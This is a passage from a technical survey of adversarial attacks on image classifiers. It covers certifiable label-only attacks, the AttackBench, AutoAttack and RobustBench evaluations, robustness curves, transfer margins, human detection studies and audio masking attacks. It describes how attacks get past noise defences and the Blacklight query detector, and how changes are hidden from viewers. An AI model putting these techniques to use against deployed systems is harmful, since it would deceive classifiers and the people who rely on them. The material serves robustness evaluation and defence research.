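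Denoising with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, reduced the change to the image from 12.95 to 9.04 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee still holds because the attack treats the denoiser as part of the network it attacks. But the number of probability estimates per image rose from about 14 to 31. Each estimate takes 500 or 1,000 queries, so a 90% guarantee takes thousands of queries per image even without the denoiser.

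### Comparison with ordinary attacks

Hong and colleagues used less noise (σ = 0.025), 50 copies per estimate and a p of only 10% in their comparisons with ordinary attacks. At 99.9% confidence, 14 errors out of 50 are enough to certify 10%. The query counts also include queries for testing samples, so the results don't show how often a single untested sample would succeed.

The table compares label-only attacks on an ImageNet network that classified about 67% of unaltered images correctly. SparseEvo is an attack designed to change few pixels. The last column gives accuracy when a defence adds random noise to every query.

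| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average queries | L2 size of the change | Accuracy with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 37.9% | 60 | 11.63 | 49.2% |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 11.4% | 255 | 22.21 | 55.7% |
| Pointwise Attack | 0% | 920 | 13.53 | 54.6% |
| SparseEvo | 0% | 1,000 | 7.68 | 61.7% |
| Certifiable attack, started with a separate network | 1.4% | 148 | 13.74 | 1.7% |
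| Certifiable attack, started by bisection | 0% | 603 | 33.14 | 0% |

When the defence adds no noise, several ordinary attacks do about as well as the certifiable attack, and SparseEvo needs a smaller change. Adding noise cut the average success rate of the ordinary attacks, including those that use the network's scores, from 69% to 25%, while the certifiable attack succeeded on 99% of images. The certifiable attack estimates a probability instead of relying on single answers, so the defence's noise adds to its own. Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected nearly all the ordinary attacks and none of the certifiable ones.

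The certifiable attack has a smaller advantage against adversarial training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 changes, it left no images correctly classified, but its average change was 8.18. Bandit, an ordinary attack that uses the network's scores, left 1.5% correctly classified with an average change of 2.44.

Defences can also exploit the noise. A detector that Hong and colleagues trained to recognise noisy images caught up to 99% of attacks at σ = 0.5, but fewer than 1% at σ = 0.025. Training the network itself on noise with σ = 0.25 increased the average distance between the original image and the centre from 2.34 to 11.84, but the attack still certified 87.2% of images. They conclude that smoothing can certify at most 12.8% of images on this network. That limit applies only to radii about as large as the attack's changes.

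*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* proposes a rival attack and compares it on ImageNet with the bisection version of the certifiable attack. According to the paper, the rival is more efficient when queries are limited, but the certifiable attack produces samples that need no final check.

### Every point, or most samples?

| | PARADE | Certifiable attack |
|---|---|---|
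| What the network misclassifies | Every point in the region | At least a share p of the samples |
| Certainty | Proof | 99.9% confidence per estimate |
| What the attacker needs | The network's weights and a suitable verifier | The network's labels |
| Largest images tested | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| L2 size of the change on CIFAR-10 | At most 0.44 | 7.39 on average (p = 90%, σ = 0.1) |

0.44 is the L2 length of a change of 0.008 to every component. The two methods attacked different networks, so the gap isn't an exact comparison of the changes they need. But it shows that proving misclassification for every point can take a much smaller change than guaranteeing a probability of misclassification for random samples, because PARADE can choose which pixels vary, while the noise affects them all.

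The certifiable attack has an advantage when something alters the image before it reaches the network. Its estimates come from the deployed system's outputs, so they already include any rounding, compression or noise the system applies to queries. PARADE's proof starts from the pixel values that enter the network. It also assumes that the verifier's arithmetic matches the network's, and Szász and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) adds that verifiers work efficiently only on a limited class of models, while smoothing treats the model as a black box.

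Neither method finds all the inputs that fool a network. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a verifier that shrinks the range of inputs while keeping every one that could cause an error, so what remains may also include inputs that cause no error. PARADE's regions contain only inputs that fool the network, but they may miss some.

According to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), describing the set exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. The paper instead uses statistical bounds, which hold with high confidence, on how much of a region produces the chosen output and how much of the full set the regions cover. An attacker could accept such a guarantee when a full proof takes too long, but even a region that almost always produces the chosen output may contain a small area where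 every attack fails.

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes a method meant to provably find a single adversarial example, rather than a set, for a black-box model. The method attacks a substitute network whose weights are known, then limits the next round's search to inputs near the example it found.

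## How large must the change be for the attack to succeed almost always?

To fool a network on nearly every input, an attacker must be allowed changes large enough to work on the inputs that are hardest to attack. The robustness-perturbation curve shows how large that is. For each size ε, it gives the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly when the attacker may make any change up to that size. The attack's success rate is 100% minus this share, counting inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack as successes.

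To draw the curve, we need to know, for each input, the size of the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose a network classifies five inputs correctly, and these sizes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4.

| Budget | Still classified correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 up to 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 up to 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 up to 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 up to 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
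| 1.4 or more | 0% | 100% |

A budget of 0.5 is enough for 80% success, but 100% success requires 1.4, almost three times as much. The budget for 100% success depends only on the input with the largest distance. If that distance were 14 instead of 1.4, the attacker would still need only 0.5 for 80% success but would need 14 for 100%.

The median and average distances that papers usually report don't show how large a change the last input needs. The median is 0.3 whether that input needs 1.4 or 14. The average, which is also the area under the curve, is 0.5, but it doesn't show that a single input accounts for more than half of the total.

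Testing on a sample of images also tends to underestimate the change needed for certain success, because the largest change that any image requires can only grow as more images are added. If an attack fools the classifier on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images with changes up to a given size, it could still fail at that size on as many as 0.3% of all such images (at 95% confidence).

### Scoring an attack by its whole curve

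Nobody knows the true smallest distances for large networks, so researchers estimate the curve by running attacks, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Researchers therefore need to compare attacks, but for years papers did this on different networks and with different amounts of computation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack can do well at one perturbation budget and badly at another, so its success rate at a single budget is a poor measure of how well it works in general.

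*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute the outputs or backward to compute gradients, so 2,000 queries allow about 1,000 steps of a simple attack. After the limit is reached, the benchmark returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack's code keeps running but can't make progress. The benchmark also saves the closest adversarial example found, because some attacks return their last result even if an earlier one was better.

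Attacks designed for a fixed budget, such as PGD, need an extra step to find the smallest distance at which they succeed. The benchmark doubles or halves the budget until the outcome changes, then bisects. All of these runs together must fit within the 2,000 queries.

For each image, the benchmark then takes the smallest change that any of the attacks found. These distances give a pooled curve, and each attack gets an "optimality" score for how close its own curve comes to it:

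score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the pooled curve up to the same budget.

Suppose the five distances above are the pooled ones, so that ε₀ = 1.4 and A* = 0.5. Another attack finds changes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0. The last exceeds ε₀, so it counts as 1.4. A is then 0.56, and the score is 0.84/0.9, or about 93%.

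Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an attack almost always succeeds. If an attack matches the pooled result on the four easier inputs but finds no adversarial example for the hardest, its curve is the same as the pooled curve everywhere below ε₀, so it scores 100% with a success rate of only 80%. Anyone who wants near-certain success therefore also needs the success rate with an unlimited budget, which AttackBench reports alongside the score. The table shows the best attack for each norm on CIFAR-10.

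| Norm | Best attack | Optimality | Success with unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 100% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 99.8% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 100% |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | 100% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight of its penalty as it runs. Under L1, a version of APGD succeeded on every image but scored only 90.9%, so it was more reliable than PDPGD but usually needed larger changes. Under L0, a version of PGD also succeeded on every image but scored only 66.7%. No attack scored 100%, so each missed some closer adversarial examples that others found. The benchmark's L0 results cover σ-zero, FMN and three other attacks, but not JSMA.

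### Faults in the tools

Many researchers take their attacks from software libraries, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues found that the same attack can perform very differently depending on the library. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. The score dropped because ART by default restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the queries before the attack has tried smaller budgets. With unlimited queries, this setting would weaken the attack much less.

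An attack's original code isn't always the best either. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L-infinity, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. AdvLib's version uses a loss based on differences between logits by default, while the original used the ordinary training loss.

Some attack code crashed. One library's version of DeepFool could fail on certain labels, another library's L0 version of FMN went outside the bounds of its arrays, and one attack's original code stopped if any image in a batch lacked a misclassified starting point. An attack that runs normally but returns changes much larger than necessary is more dangerous than a visible crash, because the result looks like evidence that the network is robust.

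### AutoAttack and its single budget

Since 2020, the standard test of a defence has been AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from two versions of APGD, their own FAB attack and Square Attack. It runs the four attacks in turn and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks with it and found that the networks' robustness had often been overstated by more than 10 percentage points.

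RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack figure unless another attack has lowered it further. It uses one budget for each combination of dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity. This gives only one point on each network's curve of accuracy against budget. Two networks' curves can cross, so their ranking can differ at another budget.

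*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens with real defences. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity changes classified 70.3% of images correctly, while a network trained to resist three norms at once classified 58.9% correctly. At larger budgets the order reverses. Across a range of L2 budgets, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

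They propose to estimate the whole curve with seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a version of APGD that they adapted to look for the smallest change. Each attack can also target any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points. Running everything on every image would take too many queries, so a greedy procedure allocates a fixed number. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries wherever they improve the average optimality score most per query. With 4,000 queries under L0, it allocates 3,200 to σ-zero and its restarts, 600 to PDPGD and 200 to FMN.

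Scionis and colleagues chose these allocations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The table shows on how many of those 13 their ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Compared on | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| L1 | Standard budget only | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| L2 | Whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
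| L2 | Standard budget only | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| L-infinity | Whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| L-infinity | Standard budget only | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest under L2. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble was already at least as strong on all 13 networks, and with 12,000 it left robust accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower on average than AutoAttack did. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was still better by 0.2 points at its usual query budget.

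The comparison is somewhat uneven. The ensemble had 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 on these networks, and often far fewer. But the ensemble's allocations weren't tuned for the standard budget. AutoAttack's whole-curve scores are approximate because it doesn't return distances. Scionis and colleagues instead ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines.

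One way to rank defences without choosing a budget is to divide the area under each network's curve by the area for an imaginary network that matches, on every image, the most robust network in the set. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that came first under L-infinity, with 87.7%, scored 25.5% under L1. The area also doesn't show how large a change the last few images need, for the same reason that an average doesn't.

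### Why the best result of many attacks is still an upper bound

Each adversarial example that an attack finds puts an upper limit on the smallest distance to any adversarial example. Pooling many attacks tightens this limit, but there may be a closer example that all of them missed. An optimality score of 100% therefore means only that no attack in the pool did better.

Attacks in a pool can miss the same example because they search in similar ways. In the one-component network from the discussion of verifiers, a hundred attacks that start by following the gradient would all report a distance of 0.5, although the closest error is at 0.3. Random restarts can help, but all the attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* use the network's gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients.

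The same logic applies to robust accuracy, which can only fall as attacks improve. RobustBench lists several networks whose AutoAttack figures turned out to be too high:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known estimate | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a substitute for an uninformative gradient |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | The same |
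| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on a related network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Mainly 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, using an operation that provides little useful gradient information to gradient attacks. The larger MeanSparse network would be the most robust on the leaderboard by its AutoAttack figure, but it comes second by the lower figure.

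Only a proof can give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, since attacks give only an upper bound. The leaderboard includes one certified CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. No useful proof exists for the most robust networks, so attacks provide the only estimate of their robust accuracy.

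An upper bound is enough for an attacker, because the change it describes works, but it is less useful to a defender. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This saves computation, but the older defence's true curve may also be lower than the measured one.

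### What current networks withstand

An undefended network has no resistance to attacks at the standard budgets. The undefended network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An older copy of the leaderboard also lists 0% for an L2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average change for an undefended GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's L2 length. Moving every component by the standard 4/255 is a change of about 3%, if a typical component is 0.5.

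Adversarial training changes this a great deal. The table combines figures from the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard with averages from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for its defended networks, the newest of which date from 2024.

| Networks | L-infinity budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 defended | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
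| CIFAR-10, best defended | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 defended | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a higher L-infinity robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

The standard budget is far too small for almost certain success against the best CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack causes errors on only about 21% of the images the network would otherwise classify correctly. However, Bunzel finds that defended networks have lower ordinary accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An attacker who accepts any wrong label doesn't need to change the images that a network already misclassifies.

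An L-infinity budget of 0.5, or about 128/255, is an upper limit on the change needed against any network, because it lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network has to give all these identical pictures one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, or 0.1% on ImageNet. This limit is far above what attacks need, and it allows changes that leave nothing of the original content.

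Some defended networks have close to zero accuracy against attacks under other norms, even at the standard budgets. The table shows four ImageNet networks, all trained to resist L-infinity changes, under the 12,000-query attack ensembles of Scionis and colleagues.

| Network | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 3.0 | L1, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.1% | 15.5% | 32.0% |
| B | 54.0% | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| C | 39.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
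| D | 29.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

An L2 change of 3.0 almost always fools networks C and D. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, this change would move each component by only about 2/255, half of what the L-infinity budget allows for every component. The L2 attack is still far more effective, because it can concentrate the change where it matters most. It fails on ten of the 1,000 images (1.0%), which take a larger budget to fool.

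CIFAR-10 networks have the same weakness. An L1 budget of 12, which is enough to move 12 of the 3,072 components over their full range, reduced the accuracy of the network that ranked first under L-infinity to 7.8%. Conversely, two networks trained to resist L0 changes classified no images correctly at 8/255 under L-infinity.

These benchmarks cover image classifiers. Large vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so an evaluator has to decide which answers count as errors before drawing a curve. Published work shows that altered images can mislead these models. *Auto-ART* cites a study that found systematic weaknesses in how agents built on such models connect words to parts of an image and use tools.

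### Paying for a confidence margin

All the distances so far are for changes just large enough to cause an error on one particular network. An attacker who can't test the image on the real target may want a more confident error. That needs a larger change, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues describe a trade-off between making the error confident and keeping the change small.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for it, written κ. Their penalty, introduced earlier with κ = 0, is in full

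g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The penalty now keeps falling after the image crosses the boundary, until the target class leads every other class by κ. In the linear example with weights (4, −3, 0) and a margin of 2, the smallest L2 change grows from 2/5 to (2 + κ)/5.

Suppose the attacker makes the change using this network, but the target is a different network with weights (2, −4, 1). The wrong class also trails by 2 in the target network. The results below ignore the limits on pixel values.

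| κ | L2 size of the change | Wrong class's lead on the attacker's network | Wrong class's lead on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.0 |

The smallest change reaches the boundary of the attacker's own network but not the other network's. With κ = 1, the change is 50% larger and fools both. Carlini and Wagner used this approach to show that high-confidence adversarial examples built on an ordinary network also fool one protected by defensive distillation.

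How much a given κ adds to the change depends on the network, because κ is measured in logits. If all the logits in the example were 100 times larger, κ = 1 would increase the change only from 0.4 to 0.402. The attacker therefore has to choose κ for each network, for example by testing how often the altered images fool other networks.

A larger margin makes the error more likely to carry over to the other network, but can't guarantee it. If the other network had weights (−3, −4, 0), raising the first component would widen the wrong class's deficit by exactly as much as lowering the second would narrow it. The wrong class would still trail by 2, however large the attacker made κ.

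## Do people notice the change?

People usually miss the tiny changes that fool an undefended network, but they notice many of the larger ones needed to fool a defended network. How often they notice also depends on where in the picture the change is and on what the experimenter asks. Noticing here means only that a viewer can tell someone altered the input, and the viewer may still name the content correctly.

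### What chance performance looks like

The simplest experiment shows one image at a time and asks whether it is altered. The detection rate from such a yes/no test means little by itself, because a participant who always answers "altered" detects every altered image. Researchers also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images that people call altered. A common way to combine the two is

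d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as before. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A detection rate of 80% gives a d′ of 1.68 if the false-alarm rate is 20%, but only 0.32 if it is 70%.

In a side-by-side test, participants see the original and the altered image together and pick the one they think is altered. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and being suspicious of every image doesn't help, because participants have to pick one. In some other experiments, participants say whether two images are identical or different. These experiments need some identical pairs to measure how often people report differences that aren't there.

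Participants can also rate how authentic each image looks. No particular rating corresponds to chance, so researchers compare the average rating for altered images with the average for real ones. If people can't tell the images apart, the averages should be about the same.

A reference image generally makes the task easier, because the viewer can look for differences instead of judging whether a single picture looks natural. Practice examples also help by showing people what to look for. Participants know that some of the images may be altered, so they probably notice more than someone who sees the same image in daily life without a warning.

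### Detection at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a yes/no survey with 330 people recruited online. The images were 224 × 224 pixel photographs of birds, altered to fool one of two types of network. Each participant first saw an unaltered photograph next to one altered with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, then another pair with a budget of 1/255, to warn them that some changes are hard to see. They then judged 50 images, consisting of ten photographs in five versions each (unaltered, and altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255).

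The table shows Redgrave and Czajka's description of the answers next to the accuracy of two of their bird classifiers under AutoAttack. One classifier was defended with a form of adversarial training that uses the mildest changes that still cause an error.

| L-infinity budget | Undefended network's accuracy | Defended network's accuracy | Did people detect the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.88% | 60.66% | – |
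| 1/255 | 0.05% | 51.35% | Almost never |
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 42.46% | Usually not |
| 4/255 | 0.01% | 26.65% | In a majority of cases |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 7.83% | In over 80% of cases |

An attacker who targets the undefended network is therefore almost certain to succeed with a change that people almost never detect. Against the defended network, even a change of 8/255 doesn't quite guarantee success, and people detect most changes of that size. Adversarial training here forces a determined attacker to make a more visible change, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

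The 80% figure warrants some caution because four in five of the images were altered. A participant who called every image altered would have been right 80% of the time overall and 100% of the time at 8/255. The gap between the figure and the false-alarm rate for unaltered photographs therefore matters more than the figure itself. Participants also saw the same bird five times, which let them compare versions from memory.

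Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small changes are more dangerous than large ones, because untrained human operators could identify the cause of most failures at 8/255. The survey supports the claim about small changes better than the claim about operators. Its participants had seen examples and were looking for alterations, but an operator who checks thousands of ordinary images may not be looking for them.

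A smaller side-by-side study found lower detection rates. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, altered photographs of faces so that image generators couldn't learn to imitate the person. The changes target a generator instead of a classifier, but the same kind of L-infinity budget limits them. For each budget, 26 volunteers compared 30 altered photographs with the originals. They could pick either image as the altered one or say that both were the same.

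| L-infinity budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

At 4/255, 273 of the 780 answers (35%) were correct. Xu and colleagues treat one in three as chance and conclude that changes of this size are indistinguishable in practice. But the 35% alone doesn't show that nobody could see the change, because people who saw no difference and answered "both are the same" were marked wrong. If another 273 answers had picked the wrong image, people would have been guessing. If only 27 had picked the wrong image and the other 480 had been "the same", people who saw a difference would have been right ten times as often as wrong.

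The two studies also found different detection rates at a budget of 8/255, over 80% in one and 60.8% in the other. Detection therefore doesn't depend on the budget alone, but the gap doesn't show that a reference image makes detection harder, because the studies also used different pictures, attacks and questions.

### Why equal changes aren't equally visible

An L2 budget of 3.0 allows very different changes to a 224 × 224 colour photograph. An attacker can change every component by about 2/255, which the survey suggests most people would miss, or turn three black pixels white, which is easy to see on a dark coat. L-infinity distinguishes these two cases, because the largest change is about 2/255 in the first and 1 in the second. But a change of 4/255 has the same L-infinity size in a clear sky as in leaves, although it is easier to see in the sky.

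Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, used this difference to hide an attack. Smooth regions contain little detail, so added noise creates patterns where there were none and can draw the viewer's eye. In a region that is already complex, the same noise adds relatively little. Their attack measures the complexity around each pixel by the entropy of the nearby grey values:

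S = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of neighbouring pixels with a particular grey value. With logarithms to base 2, a patch with a single grey value scores 0, and a patch with 32 equally common values scores 5. The attack then repeats small steps of the fast gradient sign method, but changes only pixels that score above 4.2.

When an attack is restricted to part of an image, the pixels it can still alter have to change more. In one demonstration, Göpfert and colleagues scaled the change with random patterns unrelated to the picture. The attack needed 14 steps when the average strength was 43% of the maximum, and 86 steps when it was 4%. Larger changes to fewer pixels can leave more obvious marks, so the attack has to target pixels where those marks are hard to see.

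In 2019, researchers tested whether people notice the change, using 35 participants and 80 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they made one adversarial example with the restricted attack and one with the ordinary version, which could change every pixel. Both attacks continued until the network gave the chosen wrong class a probability of 99%, so the changes were larger than the minimum needed to cross the decision boundary. Each participant saw 240 pairs of images in random order, for five seconds per pair, and answered "identical" or "different". A third of the pairs showed two copies of the original.

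People almost always called the identical pairs identical. On average, they called the ordinary adversarial examples identical less than half the time, and the restricted ones more than half the time. The two attacks differed by more than two standard deviations.

Hiding the changes in complex regions made them much harder to notice, but people still noticed some of them in Göpfert and colleagues' test. Participants called pairs of an original and a restricted example identical significantly less often than truly identical pairs. Göpfert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people didn't perceive the restricted examples as different from the originals, though they also point out faint marks around strong edges.

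Two images can look different even when the norm of the difference between them is small. In 2018, Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter showed people digits and small photographs that had been altered within the limits researchers commonly used. Some looked so different from the originals that participants often assigned the two versions to different classes.

Much of the evidence on sparse attacks comes from the attackers' own inspection of the pictures. The entropy study supports Croce and Hein's decision to confine their less visible sparse changes to areas where neighbouring pixels vary. But it tested noise spread over many pixels, so it doesn't show how often people would notice a few isolated pixels, or the pure white pixels that JSMA adds to a digit.

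### Attacks that don't limit the size of the change

Some attacks, called "unrestricted" attacks, don't use a norm to limit the size of the change. They may repaint a wall or redraw the background, on the theory that a large change can go unnoticed if the result looks natural. This avoids defences built for small changes, but with no limit on how visible the change is, researchers have to show the images to people to find out whether they notice it.

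*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard procedure for testing whether people notice the change, and applies it to six unrestricted attacks. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time and without a reference, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images were used as attention checks. The 346 people who validly completed the study gave 34,600 ratings.

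The aim here is to show that there is no difference, so Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points in either direction. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because an experiment with too few people can easily miss a real one.

Suppose real photographs score 0.05 points higher than altered ones on average. If the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.15, the attack passes at the usual 5% level, because the whole interval lies within the margin. If a smaller study finds the same gap but an interval from −0.3 to 0.4, the attack doesn't pass. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

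Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin of 0.2 from simulations. They repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and recorded each group's average rating for real photographs. In the experiment with the widest spread, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary between groups, not the smallest difference a viewer would care about.

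All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts the colours of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Recolours selected regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours objects with colours typical of them | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
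| DiffAttack | Edits the image inside a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | Generates an image close to the original in meaning | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's internal space | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 |

Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the margin. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but the p-value for ruling out a gap above 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so a test for a gap larger than 0.2 would have been highly significant.

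Natural Color Fool fooled the network most often but was the easiest attack to spot, while AdvPP was the hardest to spot but rarely worked. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the network isn't associated with being imperceptible. Their figures suggest the two may even conflict, because ranking the attacks by success gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how altered their images looked. Six attacks are too few to establish this as a general rule.

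Newer attacks weren't always harder to notice. People rated images from SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, as more authentic than those from every other attack except AdvPP. DiffAttack often smoothed textures unrealistically or damaged written text, and ACA produced new images that only vaguely resembled the originals.

The attacks were probably easier to notice than they would have been on an undefended network. Fazlija and colleagues used a network with adversarial training and selected photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence, and both choices force an attack to make larger changes. They acknowledge that the colour changes were stronger than in the examples published by the attacks' designers, and that the robust network may be the reason.

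The standard was also strict, because the instructions counted photo filters, greyscale and unnaturally sharp edges as modifications. Many photographs on the internet have such filters, so a viewer could correctly call an image modified without suspecting that someone was trying to fool a network.

People's judgements also depended on the other images they saw. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants rated even the real photographs as less authentic, and they spent more than 8 seconds on each image instead of about 6. Subtle changes apparently made them suspicious of all the images. Across all six experiments, faster participants tended to do better, but this doesn't mean that hurrying helps, because people who found the changes obvious may have needed less time.

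### Can a formula replace viewers?

The SCOOTER procedure costs about £215 per attack, so an automatic score that matched human judgement would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues compared their human ratings with several existing scores and found that some gave almost the opposite ranking. The Fréchet distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, placed Natural Color Fool closest to real photographs and AdvPP furthest away.

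Part of this reversal may come from differences in the number of images. Each attack started with the same 2,966 photographs, but only its successes counted, which left about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP. Estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high when there are few images, and the attacks with the fewest images got the worst scores.

Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they also agreed poorly with human ratings. Of 15 such scores, TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to judge image quality, agreed with the ratings most consistently. Even so, its rank correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

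Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, with instructions based on those for the human participants. It labelled 96% of the real photographs as real. It labelled about 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. GPT-4o could therefore identify obviously visible attacks for less than $5 each, but an attack that passes this check would still need to be tested on people.

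### Sound and text

An attacker can try to hide changes to a speech recording through masking, an effect in which a loud sound makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. Audio compression formats such as MP3 use the same effect to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. For each moment and frequency, the attacker can compute a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible.

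In 2019, Yao Qin and colleagues used this threshold to attack a speech recogniser. Their method first finds a quiet change that makes the recogniser output a chosen sentence. It then reduces the parts of the change that exceed the threshold while keeping the output the same. They reported that the attack succeeded on every recording they tried, and that a listening test supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

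Masking works much like hiding noise in a complex part of a picture, but the threshold varies as the recording plays, so a change that is inaudible during a loud vowel may be obvious in the pause after it. The threshold also assumes particular listening conditions. A change that passes a test on one set of headphones may become audible on a system that boosts certain frequencies.

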